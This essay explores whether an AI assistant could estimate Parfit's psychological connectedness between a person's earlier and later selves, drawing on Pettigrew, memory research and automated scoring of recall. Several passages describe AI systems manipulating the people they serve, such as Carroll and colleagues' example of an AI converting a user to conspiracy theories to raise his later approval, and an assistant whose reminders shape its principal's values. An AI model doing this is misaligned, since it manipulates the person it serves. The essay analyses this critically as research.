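# Measuring psychological connectedness: can an AI estimate how closely a person's earlier and later selves are linked?

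## What psychological connectedness is and why an AI would need to estimate it

Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between the mind of a person at one time and the mind of a person at another. A memory links the person who remembers to the person who had the experience. An intention links the person who forms it to the person who carries it out. A belief, value or character trait is a link if it lasts from the earlier time to the later one. The British philosopher Derek Parfit introduced the term in the early 1970s, in work on what makes someone the same person over time. Connectedness comes in degrees because there can be many links or few. A woman of sixty shares nearly all her memories, beliefs and traits with herself at fifty-nine and many fewer with herself at twenty, though she is the same person throughout.

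People seldom need to measure how closely their earlier and later selves are connected. An AI system that acts for one person over decades might need to, because that person (its principal) will eventually give it an instruction that contradicts an old one. Some philosophers think an earlier or later self should count according to how closely it is connected to the present one. An AI could act on that view only if it could tell, at least roughly, how close the connection is.

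### Direct connections and chains of them

Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) contrasts two views of personal identity. On the Simple View, identity is a deep further fact that holds either completely or not at all. On the Complex View, which Parfit favoured, it consists in bodily and psychological continuities, much as a nation's survival consists in the continuity of a people and a political system. Someone who knows exactly how far the Norman Conquest disrupted English life has nothing more to learn about whether "a nation ceased to exist". The psychological continuities rest on three kinds of direct relation: between a memory and the experience remembered, between an intention and the later action, and between different expressions of a lasting character trait. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) added any belief, desire or other psychological feature that a person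 keeps.

Psychological connectedness means that particular direct connections hold between a person's earlier and later selves. Continuity means that overlapping chains of strong connectedness link those selves. Parfit needed both concepts because John Locke's older theory, on which a person is whoever he can remember having been, has trouble with forgetting. A man who cannot remember putting on his shirt this morning still put it on. Continuity allows for such gaps because the links can be indirect. If on every day of the last twenty years a man remembered some of the day before, an unbroken chain of memory connects him to his self of twenty years ago, even if he now remembers nothing of that first day.

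Continuity is transitive, but strong connectedness is not. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it also holds between X and Z. A man today is strongly connected to himself yesterday, who was strongly connected to himself the day before, and so on back, yet few of the links survive between today and a day twenty years ago. Continuity is transitive because chains joined end to end make a longer chain. Identity is transitive too: if Bertie is Russell and Russell is the author of *Why I Am Not a Christian*, then Bertie is the author. Parfit could therefore use continuity, but not connectedness, in a criterion of identity. He still thought connectedness was more important, both in theory and in practice.

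Gustafsson's *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* discusses an example from Parfit that complicates the claim that continuity is transitive. A sleeping pill leaves a person awake for an hour, then erases all memory of the second half of that hour. Ten minutes before falling asleep, the man remembers taking the pill. When he wakes the next morning, he still remembers taking it but remembers nothing of those last ten minutes. If only memory counts, a chain of connections can link the late evening to the morning only by going back in time to when he took the pill. Parfit required chains to run in one temporal direction, so no chain links them and transitivity fails. Beliefs and desires that last through the night may close the gap, so the problem matters little for most lives, but it matters more for a measure based on memory alone.

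Parfit did not think it was possible to say precisely how much connectedness counts as "strong", but he offered a sufficient condition. Almost everyone keeps a large number of direct connections from each day to the next, and connectedness is strong if a person keeps at least half as many as that. Gustafsson reports the philosopher Anthony Brueckner's objection that nothing seems special about half. Gustafsson adds that a cut-off may suit identity, which is all or nothing, but is a poor fit for an account of what matters to us, which one would expect to come in degrees.

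The threshold has other drawbacks for measurement. It counts connections, whereas in the 1973 essay they vary in strength as well as number. Its unit depends on what is normal among other people. Most importantly, it concerns a single day, and Parfit himself fell short of it over twenty years. A test that nearly everyone fails over the periods of interest cannot distinguish between people, so an AI would need to estimate the degree of connectedness rather than whether it meets the threshold.

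Because connectedness is not transitive, an AI also cannot infer it over a long period from high scores between neighbouring years. Suppose an AI compares its principal each January with how he was a year earlier, and that he loses a tenth of his remaining links to any given starting point each year (the figures are invented). Every yearly comparison will show 90 per cent, but after twenty-five years only about 7 per cent of the original links will remain. The yearly comparisons would look reassuring throughout this decline because they track continuity.

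### The young Russian and his wife

Parfit's best-known example of weakened connectedness is a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife's consent can revoke, and he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the husband who asks her then as only his later self (his "corrupted" later self in the 1984 version). By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document.

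Most people think that a person of sound mind can always waive a promise made to them. Parfit set aside cases where judgement is clouded, such as Odysseus tied to the mast, or an addicted smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one, which does not release the friend. But the landowner's judgement is clear. If his wife still thinks she is bound, Parfit argued, it can only be because she thinks the man now releasing her is in some sense not the man she promised. She may feel that she has obligations to two different people.

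Talk of two selves can mislead, and Parfit was careful about it. It means that the connections within one life have weakened, not that a new kind of thing has been discovered. Similarly, "the end of medieval England" describes a change within one country's history.

An AI assistant could take the wife's place. In this version, the young man gives the assistant the power to withhold consent and tells it never to consent. It keeps his letters, diaries, and records of his purchases and conversations from that day on. At fifty, he tells it to revoke the document. The wife in the story could rely on her beliefs about the man she married, which Parfit stressed she did not choose, but the assistant would have to reach its answer from the records.

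The case is hard because most of the connections may well be intact. The landowner remembers signing the document, and he may have the same temper, friends and taste in books. But he has lost the one thing the young man declared essential. A plain count of links would rate the two men as closely connected, and the young man would have rejected that result.

### Why anyone would want a number

Many of the conclusions Parfit drew from connectedness depend on its degree. He held that a person's concern for his own future may correspond to how connected he is now to himself then. Suppose that a man faces a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. On Parfit's account, it is not irrational for him to care less about the later one, because connectedness, one of the two grounds for caring (the other is continuity), will be weaker. This discount rate hardly applies over the next month, and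 perhaps not much over the next year, but over forty years it may be steep. Parfit's view allows this discounting without requiring it. He made parallel claims about punishment and promises. A man of ninety who has deservedly won the Nobel Peace Prize, and who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty, may deserve no punishment now. Weaker connections between a promiser then and now may likewise weaken the promise.

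Elapsed time is at best a rough guide to average connectedness. Parfit said that connectedness is nearly always weaker over longer periods, but in a note to the 1973 essay he allowed that old men can be closer to themselves in childhood than to themselves in youth. Two people can also change by very different amounts in the same decade.

The most explicit use for a number comes from the theory of rational choice. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, starts from people whose values have changed or will change in ways that bear on a decision. One of them, Fernando, can sign up now to a binding scheme that will send a tenth of his pension to effective charities, and he knows that by the time he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew notes the likeness to Parfit's Russian. His proposal is to treat a person as a group whose members are that person's selves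 at different times, and to choose the option $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}P_a(s)\sum_{i}\alpha_{s,i}\,U^a_{s,i}(s)$$

Here $s$ is a way the world might turn out, $P_a(s)$ is the probability of $s$ if the person chooses $a$, $U^a_{s,i}(s)$ is how good that outcome is according to the self at time $i$, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ is the weight given to that self. The weights depend on $s$ because what happens affects which later selves the person will have.

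Some philosophers would give the values of past selves zero weight. Richard Brandt thought it strange for someone to decide partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, citing the case of Blandine, who worked for years to become a musician, lost interest two weeks ago, and now wants to study physics. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practise and study, and without their work she would have no university place to accept. Pettigrew concludes that she is at least permitted to give their values some weight. He draws on Parfit's idea of connectedness to defend giving more weight to selves whose outlook is closer to the present one, so an estimate of connectedness would enter the formula through these weights.

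In the Russian's case, suppose that giving the land away is worth 10 to the young man and 0 to the landowner, while keeping it is worth 0 to the young man and 6 to the landowner. These figures are invented, and they assume that the two selves share a common scale, a problem to which Pettigrew devotes a chapter. If the young man's weight is $w$ and the landowner's is $1-w$, giving scores $10w$ and keeping scores $6(1-w)$, so giving scores higher when $w$ is above 0.375. If the assistant takes $w$ from an estimate of connectedness, then near that point an error of a few hundredths can change who gets the estate.

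The discussion so far has not considered what causes the principal to change. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) observes that changes in value can be gradual or abrupt, and can come from within, from outside, or from no particular cause. An assistant that has talked with the principal every day for twenty-five years is one of the outside causes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem directly in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their opening example is a small-scale version of Parfit's Russian nobleman case. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. They model a person as having a cognitive state that determines how the person evaluates the AI's actions, and that those actions can change. To define influence, they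 compare how the person's evaluations evolve under the AI's policy with how they would have evolved had the AI done nothing. The AI has influenced the person if the two differ in distribution.

In another of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Scoring everything by his initial preferences avoids this, but it can lock a person into views he would have had good reason to outgrow. Using his final preferences instead rewards an AI for making him easy to please.

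Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI may do nothing in many settings. They cite Parfit, and suspect that there is no definitive notion of the best action when preferences change.

None of the eight objectives weights a person's successive preferences by the psychological connectedness between the stages of life at which the person holds them. Such weighting would be a limited compromise between the initial self and the final one, because it would give an AI an incentive to keep its principal as he is or to control how fast he changes. Comparing the outcome with inaction is also hard for a real person, since nobody has a record of the landowner's life without the assistant.

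### Quantity, proxy and estimate

Connectedness holds between stages of a person, where a stage is the person as he is at one time or over a short period. Suikkanen restates Parfit's relation in these terms in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*. An estimate of connectedness is therefore always between a named earlier stage and a named later one, such as the Russian at twenty-five, in the month when he signed, and the Russian at fifty, in the month when he asks for revocation. A third stage, at thirty-five, would have to be compared with each of the other two separately. Because connectedness is not transitive, those estimates would not determine how connected the man at twenty-five is to the man at fifty.

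The quantity, the proxy and the estimate are easy to confuse. The quantity is connectedness itself, or how far the direct links between the two stages hold. For a link to hold, the later state must exist because of the earlier one, not merely resemble it. A proxy is something observable that stands in for a link, such as the Russian's answers to the same questions about land and property at both ages. The estimate is the AI's figure for the proxy, often based on incomplete records. If the young man never answered those questions, the AI has to infer from his letters what he would have answered.

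An error at either step can make the estimate wrong, even if the other step is accurate. Two cases in Pettigrew's book show how a proxy can fail even when the record is perfect. Bill, a lifelong atheist, has always valued facing death without religious comfort, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values have not changed and that terror is stopping him from acting on them. Economists, by contrast, often treat temptation as a brief change of preferences, which would mean that Bill had changed. Brenda, also an atheist, converts in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, has a car accident on the way home, and calls for a priest as she lies dying. Her values really have changed. An AI that went by behaviour would record the same request from both and draw the same conclusion, so it would be wrong about one of them.

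An estimate suitable for the Russian's case would have to pass three tests. One is whether connectedness can be defined as a single quantity, or is only a collection of memories, intentions and values with no agreed way to add them up. The landowner who has kept everything except his ideals casts doubt on whether it is a single quantity.

Another concerns elicitation, the procedure used to draw out a memory, preference or value. If the landowner seems close to his younger self when he fills in a questionnaire but distant when he talks about his rents, the estimate may reflect the procedure more than the man.

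The last test is whether the principal can game the estimate, changing it without changing the connectedness it is meant to measure. A landowner games it if he performs the ideals of his youth for the assistant's benefit, but not if he really recovers them. Which way he would push the estimate depends on how the assistant uses it. If the assistant follows the wife's reasoning, weak connectedness means that he cannot release it from the promise, so he will want to seem very like the young man. If it uses a weighted sum in which closer selves count for more, weak connectedness shrinks the young man's share, so he will want to seem like someone else entirely. The young man can game the estimate too, since he writes the early records and can fill them with declarations that his socialism is the core of his being. Parfit saw a simple form of the problem, in which a man says that only his past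 self robbed the bank this morning. His answer was that such talk can be insincere and that other people can know it is. In the Russian's case, the assistant would have to recognize the insincerity twenty-five years later, largely from what the man himself has told it.

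## Why a resemblance between two selves is not yet a connection

Suppose the Russian landowner, at fifty, answers every question about land and property just as he did at twenty-five. He may have been a socialist all along, or he may have given up socialism at thirty and returned to it only last spring, when his daughter brought pamphlets home from university. His answers would be the same in both cases, but the causal condition is met only in the first, where he is a socialist now because he was one at twenty-five.

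*Parfit on Division*, a critical commentary on Parfit's argument, defines connectedness and similarity as fractions. The degree of connectedness between two stages of a person is the number of direct causal connections between them, divided by the largest number possible. The degree of similarity is the number of psychological features they share, divided by the number the earlier stage would share with an exact replica. In the commentary's example, a woman called Cynthia could have at most 3.7 million connections to a later self and will have 2.9 million to herself in ten years, so her degree of connectedness to that self is about 0.78. If everyone on Earth had an exact counterpart on a distant planet, Cynthia's similarity to her counterpart would be 1, but her connectedness to her counterpart would be 0. Almost everything an AI can readily observe about its principal is evidence of similarity.

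### Quasi-memory and the right kind of cause

Philosophers worked out the causal condition mainly for memory, partly to answer an objection from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. He argued that memory cannot be what makes someone the same person, because people can remember only their own experiences, so remembering an experience already presupposes being the person who had it. Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, avoided this circularity by describing quasi-memory, a kind of knowledge just like memory except that the experience may have been somebody else's.

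Shoemaker first considered quasi-memory without any causal requirement, so that a quasi-memory is accurate as long as somebody, at some time, was in a matching state. He found that someone would learn almost nothing from such a faculty. Someone who quasi-remembered an explosion in New York could not rule out that it had happened in an exact duplicate of New York, remote in space and time. Someone who quasi-remembered a stone rolling down a hill might be combining one observer's view of the upper slope with another observer's view of a different stone on a different hill. A measure that counts only matching answers has a similar weakness, because it shows that a belief occurred twice but not whether the two occurrences were connected.

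Parfit kept the causal requirement. In *What We Believe Ourselves to Be*, the chapter of *Reasons and Persons* where he defined connectedness, he distinguished three views of what the right kind of cause is. On the narrowest view, the cause must be the normal one. In his example, a climber shouts something just before a fall that knocks him unconscious. A companion later tells him what he shouted, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. The apparent memory is accurate, but people never remember the last moments before such a blow, so it must come from what the companion told him.

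On the narrow view, continuity of character survives even a radical change if the change comes from growing older, deliberate effort or a natural response to experience, but an unwanted change that someone produces by tampering with the brain breaks it. An estimator based on this view would have to account for how the principal changed as well as how much. A landowner whose ideals faded naturally over twenty years of running an estate would still have continuity of character with the young socialist, although those ideals would no longer link them.

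A wider view accepts any reliable cause, such as a machine that scans a traveller, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. An estimator would then count any psychological feature preserved by a reliable process, perhaps including the use of a well-kept diary, and would need to know how often that process preserves such features accurately. The widest view accepts any cause, so even a belief that survived by a fluke would count.

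Parfit thought that any cause is enough for what matters in survival. He compared abnormal causes to artificial eyes, which would be as good as natural ones if they gave the same visual experiences and true beliefs. He compared unreliable causes to a treatment that rarely works but completely cures a few patients, who are no less cured because they were lucky. Both comparisons assume that all the value lies in the effect, and a scene in *Parfit on Division* gives some reason to doubt that. Randolf, who must fight a duel in the morning, has had five exact duplicates of himself made and expects Felicia to be glad. She wishes he hadn't made them, because their arms have never held her. If her reaction is reasonable, people care about the history behind a state as well as the state itself, and "any cause" is too broad.

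### From two snapshots to a connection

The causal condition gives a short argument against reading connectedness straight off most data:

1. Two stages are connected only so far as the later one's states depend causally on the earlier one's.
2. Most data about a person record what he was like at two times.
3. States at two times can match without any causal dependence between them.
4. So most data do not, by themselves, show that two stages are connected.

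Even if any cause will do, as a follower of Parfit might hold, an estimator still needs some evidence about causes. It need not establish how a belief passed from the earlier self to the later one, but it must establish whether it did. A landowner who got his socialism entirely from his daughter's pamphlets did not get any of it from his younger self. One could drop the requirement of dependence and say that only the effect matters, as the comparison with artificial eyes may seem to suggest, but then Cynthia would be fully connected to her counterpart on the distant planet. Parfit's own definition of quasi-memory does not go that far, since it requires the apparent memory to depend on the past experience.

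The claim about data applies well to surveys that question the same people years apart. It applies less well to an assistant's records, which cover the years in between and sometimes include information about causes. If the landowner writes in a letter at forty that he has reread his student essays and stands by them, the letter is some evidence of how the belief lasted, though it is weaker evidence if he likes to think of himself as constant.

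A match between a person's earlier and later selves can be a coincidence, but how much this matters varies greatly. Within one life, the brain is known to carry psychological states forward, so if a man speaks French at both ages, no one seriously wonders whether he learned it twice. Coincidence is a real possibility mainly for states that have many common sources, such as political opinions and conventional values. A match therefore doesn't prove a connection, but it can be evidence of one, and strong evidence where an independent origin is unlikely.

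### A regained value and two like-minded strangers

Suppose a landowner is a socialist at twenty-five, loses that belief, and becomes a socialist again at fifty after reading his daughter's pamphlets. If the pamphlets would have converted any landlord of his age and temperament, his present socialism owes nothing to his youth, and the match between the two ages is a coincidence on all three of Parfit's views. Records from his thirties and forties would reveal the gap, but not whether his earlier belief helped the pamphlets persuade him. *Parfit on Division* treats a belief as a direct connection if the earlier belief at least partly explains the later one. On that definition, his reconversion could connect him to his younger self if he read the pamphlets sympathetically only because he had once been a socialist. Testing this would require an estimate of how the same pamphlets would have affected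 a similar man who had never been one.

Two strangers who share every trait are clearly not psychologically connected. They are alike because the same schooling, class and decade shaped them both, and neither one's traits came from the other's. An estimator therefore has to allow for baseline overlap, the resemblance that unrelated people show on the same measure.

Within one life, a later trait can resemble an earlier one without resulting from it. Suppose a steward keeps honest accounts at twenty-five and at fifty because, at both ages, an auditor inspects his books every month. The inspections produce his honesty each time, so his honesty at fifty doesn't result from his honesty at twenty-five. Comparing him with strangers whom nobody audits would make his honesty look like a lasting trait, so he has to be compared with people in the same circumstances.

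### A memory restored from a diary

At fifty, the landowner has forgotten the evening he signed the document. He reads about it in his diary from that year, and a month later he seems to remember it. Shoemaker did not count knowledge inferred from diaries or photographs as quasi-memory, but the landowner is no longer inferring anything.

The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher discussed a close parallel in "Remembering" (1966), the classic statement of the causal theory of memory. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, set out the theory's three conditions for remembering an event. The person must represent the event within certain limits of accuracy. They must have observed it or, if it was something private such as an itch, have had it. And their experience must have been "operative" in producing a state, or a series of states, that was in turn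 operative in producing the representation. An operative cause need not be necessary or sufficient for its effect. Martin and Deutscher also held that the states in between must preserve some of the structure of the experience, as a memory trace. In their example, Kent tells Gray about an accident he was in, loses all memory of it in a second accident, and then hears the story back from Gray, so that he can describe the first accident without remembering it.

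Gray has the same role in Kent's case as the diary has in the landowner's. Kent's case differs from the climber's in one respect that matters on Parfit's wider views. The climber's story came from the companion who shouted, so the climber's own experience of hearing him played no part in it. Kent's story began with Kent's own experience, just as the diary entry began with the landowner's. The apparent memory that the landowner got from the diary connects him to his younger self if any cause is enough, but not if only the normal cause counts.

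The diary may instead have revived a trace that the landowner already had. Martin and Deutscher describe a student who burns chemistry formulae into his palm with a hot needle and feels for the marks during the examination. He can give back only what he inscribed, which suggests testing whether the landowner can correctly report details that the diary leaves out. Suppose he correctly adds that his brother-in-law was present and that the lamp smoked. If the diary mentions neither detail but a letter he has never seen mentions both, he has probably retained something from the evening itself.

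The philosopher Kourken Michaelian denies that remembering requires a trace. On his simulation theory, set out in *Mental Time Travel* (2016), remembering is a kind of imagining. A person remembers an event if a properly functioning, and therefore reliable, system for constructing episodes represents it while aiming to represent an event from that person's past. The system usually draws on information stored from the original experience, but it can also work from general knowledge and what other people have said. On this view, the landowner could remember the evening even if nothing of his original experience survives in him.

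An estimator need not decide which theory defines "remembering" correctly. Connectedness requires dependence by definition, so if Michaelian is right, some genuine memories are not connections, and the estimator must check for dependence separately. The psychology behind his theory is a bigger problem for the estimator. People partly reconstruct what they recall, filling gaps with what usually happens, so an accurate description of a typical winter evening is poor evidence of a link to any particular one. Sutton and Windhorst think reconstruction is a difficulty for the causal theory too, because if remembering is constructive, there may be no clear way to set the limits of accuracy in that theory's first condition.

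### Links that the assistant keeps alive

An AI assistant can quote a person's old writing to him without being asked, whereas a diary has to be opened. If an assistant quotes a landowner's youthful letters to him every week for twenty-five years, he may still be a socialist at fifty mainly because of those reminders.

A link between two selves may still count as a connection if it depends on something outside the person. Martin and Deutscher imagined creatures who can remember only while attached to a factory-made metal box they are given at birth. They remember by means of the box, as people do by means of their brains, rather than by asking it about the past. Sutton and Windhorst compare this with the philosopher Andy Clark's example of Otto, a man with early Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook so automatically that it serves as his memory. Parfit gave an example about intentions from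 his own life. He had taken the memory-erasing sleeping pills he wrote about, and he once found under his razor a letter he had written to himself to pass on a decision. He likened this to communicating with another person.

Unlike a box or a notebook, an assistant chooses what to repeat and when, so it matters whether the value it reinforces depends on the earlier self. Suppose the young man told it to keep reminding him of his ideals, and it would have done the same for monarchism had he been a monarchist. Then his socialism led to the instruction, the instruction led to the reminders, and the reminders helped sustain the landowner's socialism. On the widest view, this is a connection. It is also one on the reliable-cause view if such reminders usually work. It is unclear whether it is one on the narrow view. A wife who reminded her husband of his ideals would be a normal influence, but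 Parfit's short list of normal causes does not settle how insistent reminders can become before they amount to interference.

If the assistant promotes socialism to everyone it serves, the landowner may hold the same values at both ages even if his earlier values don't explain his later ones. If it instilled a value in him at thirty, that value can link him at fifty to himself at thirty-one, but not to himself at twenty-five, when he had never held it. He could give the same answers at fifty in all these cases.

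An assistant that both sustains the links and estimates them is partly measuring its own work. It should at least log its reminders and who asked for them, and report separately the links that depend on them. People who use the estimate could then include or exclude those links, depending on which causes they accept. An assistant is easier to investigate than a wife in one respect, because its developers can give a copy of it a monarchist's letters and see what it would have said to him. That would show whether its reminders depend on the earlier self, but not how they affected the landowner, which is harder to determine.

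### Telling dependence from coincidence

How strongly a match supports dependence depends on how likely the match would have been without it. If $D$ means that the later state depends on the earlier one and $M$ that the two match, then

$$\frac{P(D\mid M)}{P(\text{not }D\mid M)}=\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(M\mid \text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds are even that the landowner's later view depends on his earlier one, and that dependence would guarantee a match. If four in ten comparable men favour land reform anyway, his agreement with his younger self raises the odds of dependence only to 2.5 to 1. If the match is on something that one man in a thousand would come up with independently, it raises them to 1,000 to 1. A researcher can estimate the four-in-ten rate from unrelated people who resemble him in age, class and circumstances.

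Parfit's cases of quasi-memory rely on rare detail. In one, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. She has never been to Italy, but she seems to remember lightning forking over Venice and striking both a bell-tower and the funnel of a passing tug. Paul saw exactly that, and he has kept the newspaper that reported it. Parfit also imagines a Japanese woman who claims to remember burying a bracelet, shaped like two fighting dragons, during a past life in the Bronze Age. Archaeologists find it where she said, in ground undisturbed for two thousand years. The undisturbed ground matters because a rare detail proves little if the person could have learned it in some other way. The landowner, for example, could have learned details of his earlier life by rereading his own letters over the past twenty-five years.

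Frequent records can show whether a state lasted, but not what sustained it. Weekly evidence of his socialism from twenty-five to fifty would rule out the daughter's pamphlets as its origin. It would not expose a case like the steward's, because a constant outside cause would also produce a steady record. Periods when the possible outside causes are known to have been interrupted are more useful for that. Suppose his radical friends emigrate, the censor closes their journals and he spends a year without access to the assistant. If his socialism survives all that, it probably does not depend on any of them. If it fades within a month and returns when he regains access to the assistant, the assistant was probably sustaining it.

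None of this quite shows whether this landowner would be a socialist at fifty if he had not been one at twenty-five. Since nobody can rerun his life, an answer would need a causal model of how such opinions form and last, data on people who match him in whatever affects both the earlier opinion and the later one, and the assumption that he responds as they do. With his consent, an assistant could get a little closer by experiment. It could stop mentioning a random twenty of forty early values for two years, then compare them with the other twenty. This would estimate the average effect of its reminders on his values, but it would not show whether reminders account for his socialism in particular.

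Even a correct answer to a simple counterfactual test could mislead. Suppose he never stopped being a socialist, but the pamphlets would have converted him if he had. He would be a socialist at fifty whether or not he had been one when young, so the test would find no dependence, even though his present belief did come from his earlier one. Martin and Deutscher's notion of an operative cause covers such cases, since a cause can be operative even when another would have produced the same result. To establish an operative cause, an estimator has to trace what happened between his youth and fifty, but even an assistant that had been with him every day would have records only of what he said and did.

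## Retained memories as evidence of connectedness

Of all the links between two selves, memories are the ones an assistant has the best chance of checking, because many past events leave records that do not depend on what the person later says about them. If the landowner at fifty describes the evening he signed the document, the assistant can compare his account with a letter his brother-in-law wrote the next day. What it needs to know is how many of his experiences at twenty-five he still remembers. If he had $n$ experiences in one month of that year, the share he has kept is

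$$M=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if he now remembers experience $i$ and 0 if he does not, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that experience. If all the weights are equal, $M$ is the proportion of experiences he remembers. If he regained a memory by reading his diary, whether $r_i$ is 1 depends on which causes of remembering one accepts.

How much he remembers is separate from how accurate or vivid his memories are and how important the events were. He might remember the signing vividly but be wrong about who was there, or have a faint but correct memory of a lunch that meant nothing to him.

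The weights in $M$ represent how important each event is. Suppose the month contained 100 events and the landowner remembers ten, including the signing. With equal weights, $M$ is 0.10. If the young man would have rated the signing fifty times as important as each of the other events, using his ratings raises $M$ to 59/149, or about 0.40. If the landowner now rates all the events as equally important, using his ratings returns $M$ to 0.10. The definition of connectedness does not specify whose ratings to use.

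### The Autobiographical Interview

In 2002, Brian Levine and colleagues introduced the Autobiographical Interview, now a widely used test of memory for one's own life. Lockrow (2021), in *Taking stock of the past*, followed their procedure with 352 healthy adults to test how well it works. An interviewer asks for one event from each of several periods of life, which for the older adults were childhood, the teenage years, early adulthood, middle adulthood and the past year. Each event must have a specific time and place. According to *Release of cognitive and multimodal MRI data*, which describes another study that used the interview, a two-week holiday is too long, but a single event during it is acceptable. Participants must also remember the event themselves, not just have heard about it from others, according to the same paper.

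The interviewer lets the person talk until he stops, then gives a general prompt such as "Is there anything more you can tell me?" The interviewer then asks specific questions about different kinds of detail. Finally, the person rates how vivid the memory is, how much the event changed his emotions, how significant it was then and is now, and how often he has gone over it.

Scorers divide the transcript into details, the smallest pieces of information that add something. *Automated scoring of the autobiographical interview with natural language processing* (van Genugten and Schacter, 2024) gives the example of "he had a hat", which contains one detail, and "he had a brown hat", which contains two. Internal details belong to the chosen event and include what happened, where and when, who was there, how things looked, and what the person thought or felt. External details are general facts,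 parts of other events, repetitions or asides. If the landowner says that it was snowing, that his brother-in-law held the lamp and that he was always a hothead in those days, the snow, the brother-in-law and the lamp are internal and the hotheadedness is external.

The scoring is dependable. In Lockrow's study, the average of two scorers' counts had a reliability of 0.95 for internal details and 0.86 for external ones.

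But a count of internal details doesn't estimate $M$, because the participant chooses the event and so is scored only on something he still remembers. A man who remembered just one evening from his twenties could score well by describing it. The count also rises with talkativeness. People who rated their memories as more vivid and significant gave more internal details, but they also gave more external details and used more words. When Lockrow divided internal details by the number of words, the relationship reversed, and higher ratings went with fewer internal details per word.

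Age is another complication. Younger adults gave more internal details than older ones, and people who said a lot about their most recent event tended to say a lot about their most remote one. If the landowner gives fewer internal details about his youth at seventy than he did at fifty, he may have lost memories of it, or he may now describe everything in less detail. An assistant could partly separate these explanations by also asking at both ages about the previous year, and treating a drop in detail about his youth as evidence of lost memories only if it exceeds the drop for the previous year.

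### Scoring by language models

Scoring one memory by hand takes about ten minutes, so an assistant that tracked someone for decades would have to do it automatically. Van Genugten and Schacter trained distilBERT, a small language model, to classify each sentence of a narrative as not internal, about half internal, about three quarters internal or entirely internal. They then added up the internal and external words instead of counting details, because they had found that word counts correlated closely with detail counts (0.92 on average for internal details and 0.94 for external ones).

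To test the method on new material, the researchers trained the model on four datasets and tested it on a fifth, rotating which one they left out. On three sets of autobiographical memories, its internal scores correlated with human counts at 0.89, 0.77 and 0.75, and its external scores at 0.73, 0.80 and 0.66. The set with the lowest correlations consisted of speech transcribed with little punctuation and all its hesitations. The model often confused internal with external details in that set, but this confusion disappeared when the researchers punctuated a sample of 100 narratives by hand. An assistant that works from ordinary conversation would face the same difficulty.

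More recent studies have used general-purpose chat models. In *Rich autobiographical memory recall benefits from both novelty and similarity*, Welch, Schelkun and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4 to divide descriptions of everyday events into pieces and classify each piece. Across 657 descriptions, its counts of event details correlated at 0.71 with those of three human raters. In *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*, Kleiman, Rader and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o score how well 28 people retold a short story, and found correlations of about 0.65 with human raters. Some methods reach correlations of around 0.99, but *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments* notes that these come mainly from passages of about 60 words.

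Newer models probably agree with human raters more closely than these did, but two problems would remain. A correlation shows that the model ranks narratives much as people do, but a model that always counted twice as many details would have the same correlation, and calculating a share like $M$ requires an accurate count. Also, if an assistant replaced its scoring model when its principal was forty, it could mistake a difference between the models for a change in him.

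The other problem is that the scoring depends on the form of a narrative, whatever its source. Van Genugten and Schacter also tested their model on people's descriptions of imagined future events and on fiction written for an experiment. The model identified internal details in these texts about as well as in some of the memories, with correlations of 0.77 for older adults' imagined futures and 0.74 for the fiction. A landowner who invented a detailed evening would therefore get a high score from both the model and a human scorer.

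### Recall checked against a record

To find out how much of what people recall is true, researchers need to know what happened. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, used a mask-fitting procedure that a hospital required of its employees and an audio-guided art tour designed for the experiment. Younger and older adults freely recalled these events two days to two years later. The researchers divided each account into details and checked every verifiable one.

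Between 93 and 95 per cent of those details were correct, and accuracy did not fall with the participant's age or the age of the memory. In *How accurate is our memory?*, his summary of the study for TheScienceBreaker, Diamond adds that 76 per cent of participants made at least one error. He also reports a survey in which memory scientists and other academics were told how the study worked and predicted that more than half of the details would be wrong.

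According to the Association for Psychological Science, however, participants recalled at best about 25 per cent of the experience, and their memories became less detailed and less vivid over time. Recall can therefore be highly accurate even when $M$ is very low. Everything the landowner says about his twenty-sixth year may be true even though he has forgotten nearly all of it.

Heyworth and Squire (2019), in *The nature of recollection across months and years*, followed this decline for up to 2.6 years. They took healthy volunteers on a guided walk and compared their later recollections with those of patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes, the brain region most important for forming memories of events. The patients' accounts were thin and oddly worded, and over the months the healthy volunteers' accounts came to share many of the same features.

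The landowner's interval is 25 years, about ten times as long. If ordinary days continue to fade, nearly everyone at age 50 will score close to zero for a random day from when they were 25, and the measure will no longer distinguish people who have changed from those who have not. Lockrow's participants still described childhood events, though with fewer details than recent ones, but they had chosen events they still remembered.

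### Counting experiences

The denominator of $M$ is the total number of experiences in the earlier period, and nobody has a full list of those. It is also unclear what counts as one experience. An evening could count as a single experience, as one for each conversation, or as one for each thing he noticed.

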